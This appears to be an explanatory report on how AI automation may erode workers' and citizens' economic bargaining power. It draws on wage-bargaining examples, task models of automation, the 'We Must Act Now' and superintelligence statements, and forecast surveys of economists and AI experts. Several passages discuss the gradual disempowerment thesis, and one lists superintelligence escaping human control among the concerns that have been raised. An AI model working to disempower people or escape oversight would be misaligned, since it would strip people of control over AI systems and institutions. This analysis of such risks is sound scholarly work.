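# AI, Labor Displacement and the Loss of Human Economic Leverage: How Far Economists, Ethicists and Alignment Researchers Agree

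## What economic bargaining power is and where it comes from

Economic bargaining power, or economic leverage, is the ability to get better terms from an employer or a government because it would lose something if you withdrew your work, taxes or obedience. Most people get their income by working for someone else, and their terms depend partly on how much the employer needs them. An employer who cannot easily find another welder pays welders more. A government that needs its citizens' taxes and its soldiers' obedience has a reason to keep both reasonably content. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect this leverage because it can do some of the work for which employers and governments have needed people. Economists, ethicists and AI safety researchers have each written about what happens to people who work for a living when others need their work less.

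### Displacement and the labor share

Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that employers paid people to do. A task is a step in production and is usually smaller than a job. In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) give the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, spinning the yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts, marketing and shipping. A person or a machine, including software, can do each step. A loom may take over the weaving while the firm still employs designers.

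Displacement therefore does not have to raise unemployment. Reapers, harvesters and later tractors displaced many farm workers, while factories and offices were hiring for jobs that had hardly existed before. Economists use "new tasks" for work that technology creates and that people do better than machines, and they call the effect of these tasks on demand for labor "reinstatement".

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as opposed to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Statisticians compute it for a sector by dividing what employers pay for labor by the value of the sector's output, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service. For American business outside farming, it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began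 in 1947, according to preliminary official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AI alignment researchers, puts the American labor share at around 60 percent and describes it as remarkably stable for over a century. Both levels can be right because the paper measures the share against the whole of GDP, but the record low is hard to reconcile with "stable".

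Pay can rise while the labor share falls. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay after inflation rose 1.0 percent and output per hour rose 2.1 percent, so workers earned more per hour but received a smaller share of what they produced. The labor share alone is also not enough to identify the cause of a decline. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu 2021), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cites other economists who trace part of the decline since the 1980s to firms moving labor-intensive work abroad.

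### Outside options

An outside option is what one side of a bargain gets if the two sides don't agree. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Changing the rules* illustrates this with a polluting company called Bunker and one of its workers. The worker's quality of life is 50 on the book's scale if she leaves town, and Bunker's profit is 60 if it has to close its local plant. Bunker makes the first offer and offers as little as it can, so the worker ends up with 51 and Bunker with 169.

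Then her alternatives improve, perhaps because cleaner firms open nearby or the government raises unemployment insurance, and leaving town is now worth 80 to her. Bunker has to offer 81 to keep her and is left with 139. She does the same job as before but is 30 better off, because she could do without it more easily.

Economists also use "bargaining power" in a narrower sense. CORE Econ's *Glossary* defines it as a side's advantage in securing a larger share of the rents, which are what the two sides gain over their outside options by dealing with each other. By that definition the worker has gained almost no bargaining power, since she got 1 of the 110 units of rent before and gets 1 of 80 now. Someone's terms can improve because she gets a larger share of the rents or because her outside option improves, and they can worsen for the opposite reasons. The broad sense of leverage, getting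 better terms because the other side would lose something, covers both. The distinction matters for AI because a machine can worsen a worker's terms without changing how the two sides split the rents.

### A wage bargain, with and without a machine

For example, a worker might produce goods worth 40 an hour for an employer who would produce nothing without her, and she could earn 15 an hour elsewhere. Any wage between 15 and 40 leaves both better off than if they parted, so the gain from agreeing is 25 an hour. If they split it equally, her wage is 15 plus 12.5, or 27.5.

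A machine that can do the same work for 20 an hour comes on the market. The employer will no longer pay the worker more than 20, because above that the machine is cheaper. The gain to be split is now only 5, and an equal split gives a wage of 17.5. The worker still produces 40 an hour but takes home 10 less, which the employer keeps. The labor share at this employer falls from about 69 percent to about 44 percent. The employer has not bought the machine or dismissed anyone, so a count of displaced workers would not include this worker.

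If the machine costs 12 an hour, the employer will pay the worker at most 12, and she won't accept less than the 15 she can earn elsewhere. This is displacement, and she takes the other job. She is now 12.5 an hour worse off than at the start, but she had already lost 10 of that while she still had her original job.

The most an employer will pay a worker is the value of her output or the cost of a machine that could replace her, whichever is lower. The wage generally lies halfway between that amount and the least she will accept.

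| Illustrative case | Least she accepts | Most the employer pays | Gain to split | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 15 | 40 | 25 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Machine costs 20 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| Machine costs 12 | 15 | 12 | none | no job | 28 |
| Machine costs 12, other jobs pay 10 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 11 | 29 |

In the last case, the other firms that might hire her also have the cheap machine, and their offers have dropped to 10. She keeps her job, at 11 an hour. Whether a cheap machine leads to job loss or low pay therefore depends on the worker's other options, and the worst case for her can look better than the one before it if we consider only employment figures.

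The example assumes that the machine does the job as well as she does, that the employer could install it tomorrow, and that both sides know this. If installation takes a year, or the machine makes mistakes, the employer's threat to replace her is weaker and her wage will be somewhere between 17.5 and 27.5. Laws can also change the result. If the machine costs 20, a minimum wage of 19 would raise her pay and leave her in the job, while one of 21 would lead the employer to replace her.

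Leduc and Liu modeled the same mechanism on a larger scale, fitting their model to American data from 1985 to 2018. In the model, a firm can fill a vacant job with a robot later, so the vacancy is worth something to the firm even while it stands empty. This gives the firm a stronger fallback in bargaining, which holds wages down "even if robots are not actually adopted". The ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers fluctuates about 37 times as much as wages do, both in the model and in the data, but only about 9 times as much in a version without automation. The match is not an independent test, because they fitted the model to these same series. The failure of the version without automation to match the data is more informative, but it is indirect evidence at best. The model also includes an effect that helps workers, since firms open more vacancies when vacancies are worth more, and job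 seekers find work sooner.

More direct evidence comes from comparing workers who face different degrees of automation threat. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019), an unpublished paper on American survey data, finds that wages are lower in occupations that are easier to automate, and that the effect is larger where unions are stronger. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren 2025) studies German manufacturing, where the average worker receives 79 cents of the last euro their work brings in. In areas of East Germany where unions were weaker, exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs. To keep local conditions from driving the result, Byambasuren predicted each region's exposure from the use of robots in other rich European countries.

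The two papers' findings on unions conflict. A strong union may have won pay far above what its members could earn elsewhere, so the threat of automation has more pay to erode, or it may stop the employer from using the threat at all. Both explanations are plausible, and the papers' countries and methods differ too much to choose between them. Neither paper tests present-day AI. Arnoud used an older index of how easily machines could do each occupation, and Byambasuren used data on industrial robots up to 2018.

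### Why the worker's fallback is what it is

The example depends on there being a gain to split. That gain exists because hiring and job hunting take time and money. In the economist's ideal of a perfectly competitive market, there would be no gain. The worker could get the same wage elsewhere and the employer could immediately hire an equally good worker, so neither would lose anything if the other walked away.

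The example also took the worker's fallback of 15 as given. Reuss (2020), in *The Power of Capital*, a teaching module for economics students, sets out the objection of radical economists, whose school descends from Karl Marx, that employers have power over workers even where many employers compete. People without property need not work for any particular employer, but they may have little choice except to work for some employer. A farmer with land can live off it, while one without land must rent or work for wages. On this view, workers' bargaining power depends on who owns what as well as on the price of the machine, because ownership decides whether the worker's fallback is 15, 25 or nothing.

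The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, applies a similar idea to law in its project *Unequal Power*. The institute holds that power between employers and employees is inherently unequal, and that courts which presume equality use it to justify limits on employees' rights, including forced arbitration. This is advocacy, and the project's summary offers no measurements. But it does identify a factor the arithmetic leaves out, since legal rules made outside the negotiation partly determine what a worker can refuse.

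### Consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials

People are also needed beyond the individual workplace. Firms need them as consumers, whose spending Kulveit and colleagues put at around 70 percent of American GDP. Governments need them as taxpayers and as the soldiers and officials who carry out orders. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security forces with people, who may question or refuse an order.

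Each of these needs gives people something to withhold. In a strike, workers, including public officials, withdraw their labor together, so the employer or government loses a whole operation rather than one replaceable person. In a boycott, consumers stop buying and the seller loses revenue. In a tax revolt, citizens refuse to pay, which exposes how much the government relied on most of them paying without being forced.

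In the wage example, suppose a strike also idles equipment, so that each absent worker costs the employer 50 an hour instead of 40. The equal split then gives a wage of 32.5. But if the 20-an-hour machine is ready to start, the employer would pay no more than 20, however much a strike would otherwise cost, and the wage is again 17.5.

Some of these kinds of leverage depend on others. Most consumers have money to spend because they work, and much of what they pay in tax comes out of wages. A worker whose pay falls from 27.5 to 17.5 therefore also has less money to withhold from a shop or a treasury. A government that could do without tax revenue would have little to fear from a tax revolt. Rentier states are roughly in this position, because they live on income such as oil revenue and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. The leverage of soldiers and officials does not depend on their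 pay in the same way and lasts as long as the state needs people to do their work. A vote is a legal right, which the voter holds whether or not anyone needs her work.

### Three literatures

Economists who write about AI and work study wages, employment and the division of income between workers and owners. Many, including Acemoglu and Restrepo, treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. They rely on formal models and data about industries, firms and households.

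In this report, "AI ethicists" means writers who study the people who build AI systems and the people who work under those systems. Their themes include data work, which is labeling, rating, moderating and collecting the data used to build AI systems, and the power of employers, including those who use software to hire, schedule or monitor staff. They come from philosophy, law, sociology and computer science, and often use interviews and case studies.

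Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people want. Many of them worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" for how far economies and states give people what they want. Their thesis of gradual disempowerment is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them there, without any sudden takeover. The thesis rests on implicit alignment, their term for the tendency of institutions to serve people because institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation.

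These labels describe bodies of writing, and some authors contribute to more than one. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI may replace workers in a way that earlier machines did not comes from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz.

Economists, ethicists and alignment researchers all write about people who stand to lose leverage, but they are describing the same process only if they agree on its first cause, the steps that follow and what would interrupt them. Whether they agree on these affects what anyone should do about the loss. For example, free retraining might raise the worker's fallback from 15 to 20, but it would not make a government need her taxes.

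## What joint statements and expert surveys show about agreement

In July 2026, economists of the left and right, AI researchers and executives at the leading AI companies signed a joint statement about AI and the economy. Their signatures show a shared concern, but not agreement on what causes people to lose leverage. A shared forecast would not show that agreement either, because two economists may both expect fewer adults to be working in 2050, one because machines will be cheaper than people and the other because the population is aging. Statements mostly measure concern and surveys mostly measure forecasts, so evidence of whether people agree on causes has to come from the wording they were willing to sign and from where their forecasts diverge.

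### "We Must Act Now"

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organized the statement, which came out on July 13, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 people had signed by then, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later, close to 2,000 had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

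The four-sentence statement says that AI may become far more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks it lists include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build the incentives, safeguards and institutions that would steer AI toward complementing people. AI complements people when it makes their work worth more. In the wage example above, a complementary machine would raise the 40 an hour that the worker produces instead of capping her pay.

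The economists who signed include Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, and the signatories from AI companies include Google's Jeff Dean, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's Noam Brown, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The AI researchers who signed include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. Even the organizers are not clearly divided between economists and the AI industry, since Korinek is on leave from the University of Virginia at Anthropic and Cunningham works at METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.

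The only harm the text names is job displacement. It does not mention political power, workers' bargaining power, the labor share or the people who label and moderate data. Axios attributed the broad support to the organizers' decision to keep the text "tight and vague".

The signatories' comments point to different causes. Korinek worries about speed, because societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. Agrawal thinks political and economic institutions will determine whether living standards rise broadly or wealth concentrates. Acemoglu points to what the companies have chosen to build, and wrote on X that today's pursuit of AGI amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Senior people at OpenAI, which was founded to build AGI, signed the same text as he did. If Korinek is right, better preparation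 would help even with no change in how AI develops, but if Acemoglu is right, the companies also have to build something else.

Acemoglu says he had refused to sign the first version and helped revise it, in an account quoted in Noahpinion's *Why I didn't sign the "We Must Act Now" statement (yet)*. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who wrote the post, objects most to the phrase about steering AI. He guesses that this phrase was Acemoglu's contribution, although Acemoglu did not say which part he changed. Smith argues that nobody knows, while inventing a technology, whether it will complement workers or replace them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would soon be out of work, but their hiring and salaries rose. Smith adds that employment rates for young adults are about where they were before ChatGPT, so doing nothing may be the better policy.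 John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution similarly criticized policymakers who would act "before they have any idea what they're doing".

These objections came from people who write about economics and concern the remedy, whereas an ethicist would more likely object to what the statement omits. Some ethicists may well be among the nearly 2,000 signatories, and at least one early signatory works close to their subject. *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) mentions Roshni Raveendhran, a business professor who studies technology, human behavior and the future of work. But none of the people Stanford or the press singled out is known for research on data workers. The statement is therefore good evidence that economists, AI researchers and AI companies share a concern about displacement, but weak evidence of what ethicists think.

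Bengio went further in a separate comment in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). He called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, which he thought risked "leaving most citizens behind". The joint statement refers to jobs, whereas Bengio referred to citizens and treated democracy as the means of protecting them. His concern is still some way from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They worry that democracy itself may stop working for people once the state no longer needs their labor, while Bengio assumes that citizens can still choose.

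### The Statement on Superintelligence and other coalitions

Bengio had also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released in October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They want the ban to stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

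Work comes up only in the paragraph of context below the demand, in a list of concerns that others have raised about superintelligence. The list begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and goes on to losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then to national security and possible human extinction. The authors list economic obsolescence and disempowerment together but do not claim, as the gradual disempowerment thesis does, that one leads to the other. A signatory could think that superintelligence would end most paid work and, separately, that it might escape human control. She could also support the ban only because of the risk of extinction.

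The Decoder's news article *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* softened the wording further, describing the economic concern as "economic upheaval". People can recover from an upheaval, so the phrase loses the suggestion in "obsolescence" that employers would have no further use for them.

The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures on the statement, including those of eight Nobel laureates and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, counted over 50,000 signatures and five laureates, perhaps at an earlier date, and noted that religious leaders and politicians from both left and right had signed. The signatures show broad support for a ban, but not what the signatories expect to happen to wages. The statement's list of concerns also omits employers' power and data work.

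AI ethicists opposed an earlier letter from the same institute. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the harms of large language models, and four of that paper's authors replied through the research institute DAIR (2023). They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but they wanted the people most affected to have a say, including workers traumatized by filtering the outputs of AI systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their view that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The harms they list include the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands.

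Both sides in 2023 were worried about power, but the ethicists rejected the letter because they placed the cause in what companies were already doing rather than in a future system's abilities. They were replying to the 2023 letter, so their response does not show what they think of the 2025 statement. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, later also emphasized what is already happening. Speaking of a joint statement that her institute helped to organize during the debate over President Trump's AI action plan, she said that the rollout of AI is already pushing down wages and devaluing work.

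More recently, unions and AI safety groups have both signed the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January. Its preamble describes a "race to replace" in which machines take over first from creators, counselors, caregivers and companions, and later from most workers and decision-makers, concentrating power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". This is closer to a causal account than anything in the two larger statements, because it presents the concentration of power as a result of replacement. The preamble does not explain why replacement would have this effect. Institutions might gain power because they no longer need workers, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, or because machines are making more of the decisions.

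The organizations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. They also include the AI Ethics and Governance Institute, as well as Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. None of these organizations is a body of academic economists.

A letter to Congress comes closer to uniting all three groups. Its signatories include the Economic Policy Institute, the Future of Life Institute, several large unions, and Data & Society, which studies the social effects of data and automation. They told Congress that it has a responsibility to act for workers and communities. Economists who think weak labor law keeps wages down could sign that, and so could people who fear a future in which nobody needs workers.

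### What economists and AI experts forecast

Forecasts are easier to compare than statements because they are numbers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026 and reported them in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a verified record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Most of the analyses combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts", so the differences below are not between economists and company staff alone.

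The sample is weak because only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts, or 3 percent, finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. Only two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, so the survey included hardly any economists as prominent as the laureates who signed "We Must Act Now". The economists who took part were younger and more European than those invited. Reweighting by experience and region made little difference, but it cannot correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

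Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including those of freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

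An ability counts in these scenarios only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people can. Respondents judged for themselves how quickly firms would then adopt the technology. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

They then forecast American economic figures, once taking everything into account and once under each of the three scenarios. The table gives median forecasts for 2050. Labor force participation is the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

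| Measure | Recent value | Economists, all things considered | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation | 62.6% (2025) | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% (2025) | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth of households | 71.2% (2023) | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Labor share | 55.5% (2025) | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 (2023) | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

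Economists and AI experts agree on the direction of every change. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expect much faster growth than economists do, but also a smaller labor share, a lower median household income and higher unemployment (8 percent, against the economists' 6 percent). Each figure is a separate median, so there may be no respondent who gave all of these forecasts, but the pattern is what one would expect if more of the gains went to the owners of machines.

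Economists expect most displaced workers to leave the labor force, since their unemployment forecast barely changes. They expect participation to drop to 59.2 percent even if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues attribute to AI a little over half of the fall in participation under rapid progress. The 4.2-point gap between the two scenarios equals roughly 11 million of about 270 million adults, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. They caution that worlds with fast and slow AI would differ in other ways too.

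These forecasts are in some tension with the July statement. Growth of 3.5 percent is lower than the American average from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth held about 80 percent of wealth in the late 1930s. The median economist therefore does not expect a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution, even if machines surpass people at most tasks. But the signatories wrote only that such a transformation could happen, and the surveyed economists gave some probability to extreme outcomes. Their pooled estimates for the rapid scenario put the chance of participation below 45 percent in 2050 at about one in seven. A person can accept the median forecast and still think that the less likely, extreme outcomes are a good reason to sign.

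Opinion on the speed of AI progress may also have shifted while the survey was running. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is surveyed monthly, thought rapid progress more likely than this survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

If the forecasters differ only over how good AI will become, better evidence about AI would settle their disagreement. Cunningham, one of the organizers of "We Must Act Now", took roughly this position in 2025, arguing that the disagreement is about AI rather than economics. Karger and colleagues tested this claim.

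Two economists' average forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how it would affect the economy. Suppose both expect labor force participation of 55 percent with rapid AI progress and 60 percent without it. If one gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other gives it 30 percent, their average forecasts are 59.5 and 58.5 percent. Now suppose both give it a 20 percent chance and still expect 60 percent participation without it, but one expects 58 percent with it and the other expects 50. Their average forecasts are then 59.6 and 58 percent.

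Most of the disagreement in the survey is about what would happen to the economy under a given scenario. For participation in 2050, differences between economists who assumed the same scenario account for about 40 percent of the total variance in the forecasts, while differences in the odds they gave to the scenarios account for 0.2 percent. Nearly all of the rest is each economist's own uncertainty. The pattern is the same for growth, wealth and unemployment, although individual uncertainty accounts for a larger share there. Differences between the professional groups are also small compared with differences within each group, so knowing that someone is an economist does little to predict their forecast.

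The test has a particular limit for forecasts about work, because each scenario combines office tasks with physical ones, and two people who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured different machines. Someone who imagined excellent software but clumsy robots would expect fewer lost jobs than someone who also imagined capable robots. That difference comes from their assumptions about AI, but the calculation would count it as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues reply that respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This reduces the problem, but it does not show that they all departed by the same amount.

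The survey's closest measure of causal beliefs is the explanations respondents wrote for their forecasts. For participation, economists most often mentioned AI taking over jobs, workers moving and retraining, demographic change and past trends. For wealth, they mentioned the shift of income from labor to capital, tax and redistribution, and who owns the AI infrastructure. On wealth, their concerns are fairly close to those of ethicists and alignment researchers, who also ask who owns the systems. But the main results include no forecast of how much influence citizens will keep over their government.

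Groups with similar forecasts also disagreed about policy. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation the most of six policies, but only 13.7 percent of them supported it. Support was 34.6 percent among AI experts and 57.1 percent among the public, even though the public's forecasts differed only modestly from the economists'. All three groups favored retraining for displaced workers, including 71.8 percent of economists and 69.2 percent of AI experts.

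Other surveys cover fewer of the groups. The best-known earlier one, by AI Impacts in 2023, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and the median answer was 2047. That forecast concerns ability, comes from one profession, and predates most of the systems now in use. In 2025, the Clark Center's panel of leading American economists mostly agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but was unsure of its size. The Wall Street Journal polled 16 economists about a month before the July statement, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth, which shows little agreement on the one risk that the statement names.

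None of these surveys treats ethicists as a separate group, although some may be among the policy researchers. Their omission affects which questions the surveys ask as well as the answers they get. A forecast that the labor share will fall to 45 percent, for example, does not distinguish workers who lose their jobs to machines from workers who keep them at lower pay.

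## Economists: automation, wages and the division of income

Economists can explain how AI might lower wages without assuming unfair employers or corrupt governments. In the strongest version of their account, wages can fall while the economy grows, even if markets work perfectly and employers pay people exactly what their work adds to output. The account builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, in which automation both takes work away from people and raises demand for the work they still do.

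### The task model

The model arranges all the tasks in an economy along a line one unit long, with the tasks at which people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Machines do the tasks below a certain boundary, and people do those above it. If the boundary lies 0.40 of the way up, people do 0.60 of the tasks. In the simplest version, firms always spend the same fraction of their money on each task, so the labor share equals the share of tasks that people do, which here is 0.60.

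Automation moves the boundary between machine and human tasks up by letting machines do tasks that only people could do before. New tasks move it back down. They enter at the top of the line, and because the line keeps its length, old tasks done by machines drop out at the bottom. The textile industry, for instance, gained computerized design and new kinds of market research long after machines had taken over weaving. Making an existing loom faster doesn't move the boundary and has little effect on the labor share.

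Automation also raises productivity. Firms adopt machines because they are cheaper than workers, and lower costs let firms produce more, which requires more of the tasks that people still do. Total pay rises if this productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect and falls if it doesn't.

Suppose output per worker is 100 and the labor share is 0.60, so the average wage is 60. Machines then take over tasks until the labor share is 0.50. If output per worker stays at 100, the average wage falls to 50, even if everyone keeps a job. If output per worker rises to 110, the wage is 55, and it takes a rise of 20 percent, to 120, to bring the wage back to 60. If new tasks raise the labor share to 0.55, output per worker has to rise by only about 9 percent to keep the wage at 60.

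Cost savings alone are unlikely to produce a 20 percent rise. If machines do a tenth of all tasks for 30 percent less than people did, firms save about 3 percent of their costs. Output per worker at first rises by about that much, and the average wage is about 51.5. But firms then have a reason to buy more machines, and this investment can raise output much further. The effect on wages depends on how much cheaper the machines are and how quickly investment follows.

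Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude, contrary to most popular worry about AI, that brilliant machines threaten workers less than "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced human representatives without doing the job especially well. The same reasoning suggests that automation helps workers more where labor is scarce and expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this might be why automation appears to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are aging rapidly, than in the United States.

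### What the model makes of American history

American farming shows that demand for labor can rise even as machines displace workers. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. Agriculture made up about a third of the economy, so workers as a whole could have lost a lot. But production moved from farms to factories, which paid a larger share of their income to workers and kept creating new kinds of jobs. The labor share in industry rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent in 1890.

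Acemoglu and Restrepo split the growth of total pay in the American private sector since the Second World War into its sources. The table gives the main ones per head of population, in percent per year.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of total pay | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement by new tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |

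In the postwar decades machines displaced many workers, but new tasks offset almost all of that displacement. After 1987 displacement sped up and new tasks for workers appeared more slowly, which reduced demand for labor by about 10 percent over thirty years. Productivity also grew more slowly, as one would expect if many of the new machines were only slightly more productive than the workers they replaced.

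However, Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred, rather than observed, the movement of tasks between people and machines. They took the change in each industry's labor share, subtracted what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, and attributed the remainder to displacement if it was negative and to new tasks if it was positive. This is valid if markets are competitive. But if an industry's unions collapsed and its employers held wages down, the labor share would fall without any new machines, and the method would record displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo did relate their results to separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries, so the displacement they measured probably does not reflect only lost bargaining power. Still, the table cannot show how much of the decline came from automation and how much from lost bargaining power.

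### When machines can do every task

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people keep some tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) asks what happens to wages as machines become able to do nearly all of them. It ranks tasks by complexity, roughly the amount of computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking on two legs over uneven ground, which people find easy, needs a great deal. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks.

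As machines take over more tasks, wages first rise and then fall, because people earn a premium only while their work is scarce. An example is an economy with eleven equal tasks, ten units of machines and one unit of labor, where a unit of either does the same amount of any task that both can do. When machines can do five of the tasks, each of those gets two units of machines, while the unit of labor is spread over the other six. Human work is scarce, so wages are high. When machines can do ten of the tasks, each of those gets one unit of machines, and the last task gets the whole unit of labor. Human work is then no scarcer than machine work, so an hour of it earns only what a machine doing the same amount would earn.

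Korinek and Suh calculated how wages would change in an economy with this ratio of machines to labor. Wages rose steeply until machines did about 80 percent of tasks, then fell by about 85 percent before machines could do all of them.

Saving and investment can push wages back up, because human work becomes scarce again when the stock of machines grows. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

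| Scenario | Assumption about human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Complexity has no upper limit, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complexity has an upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines reach the upper limit in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
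| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some tasks of unlimited complexity remain | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

The outcome depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between the scenarios. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, however much people save. If there is none, wages can rise forever, provided that automation does not outpace investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. This threshold illustrates the balance between automation and investment but is not a forecast, since the same parameters imply that a fully automated economy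 would grow by 18 percent a year.

The case for an upper limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so a powerful enough machine could do anything a brain does. As a claim about what is possible, this seems hard to dispute. Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks look like an answer, because people have always found other work, but Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine basic mental functions that people already had. Prompt engineering, which is writing instructions for AI systems, consists of deciding what you want, writing, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If Korinek and Suh are right, a new job helps workers only if it requires some function that machines can't yet perform cheaply, and once machines can perform all of them, inventing new jobs no longer raises wages.

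Society can also limit automation. People may want priests, judges and lawmakers to be human even when machines do the work equally well, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. Korinek and Suh considered a government that slows automation to keep wages rising as fast as possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, it would start in about year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the lost output would be small at first and eventually amount to almost everything the economy could have produced.

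Some of their other extensions are less favorable to workers. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even when human tasks have no upper limit. In one example, wages peak after about ten years even though the fixed resource receives only a tenth of income. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of highly skilled people may earn more and more while machines replace everyone else. But AI that automates research would raise the productivity of people as well as machines, so wages could start rising again after a collapse.

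### What sets wages when the labor share goes to zero

In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), the labor share collapses completely, but wages fare better than one might expect. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that AGI makes it possible to do any work with enough computing power, or "compute", and that the supply of compute grows without limit. This covers physical work too, because he includes the energy that machines need in compute.

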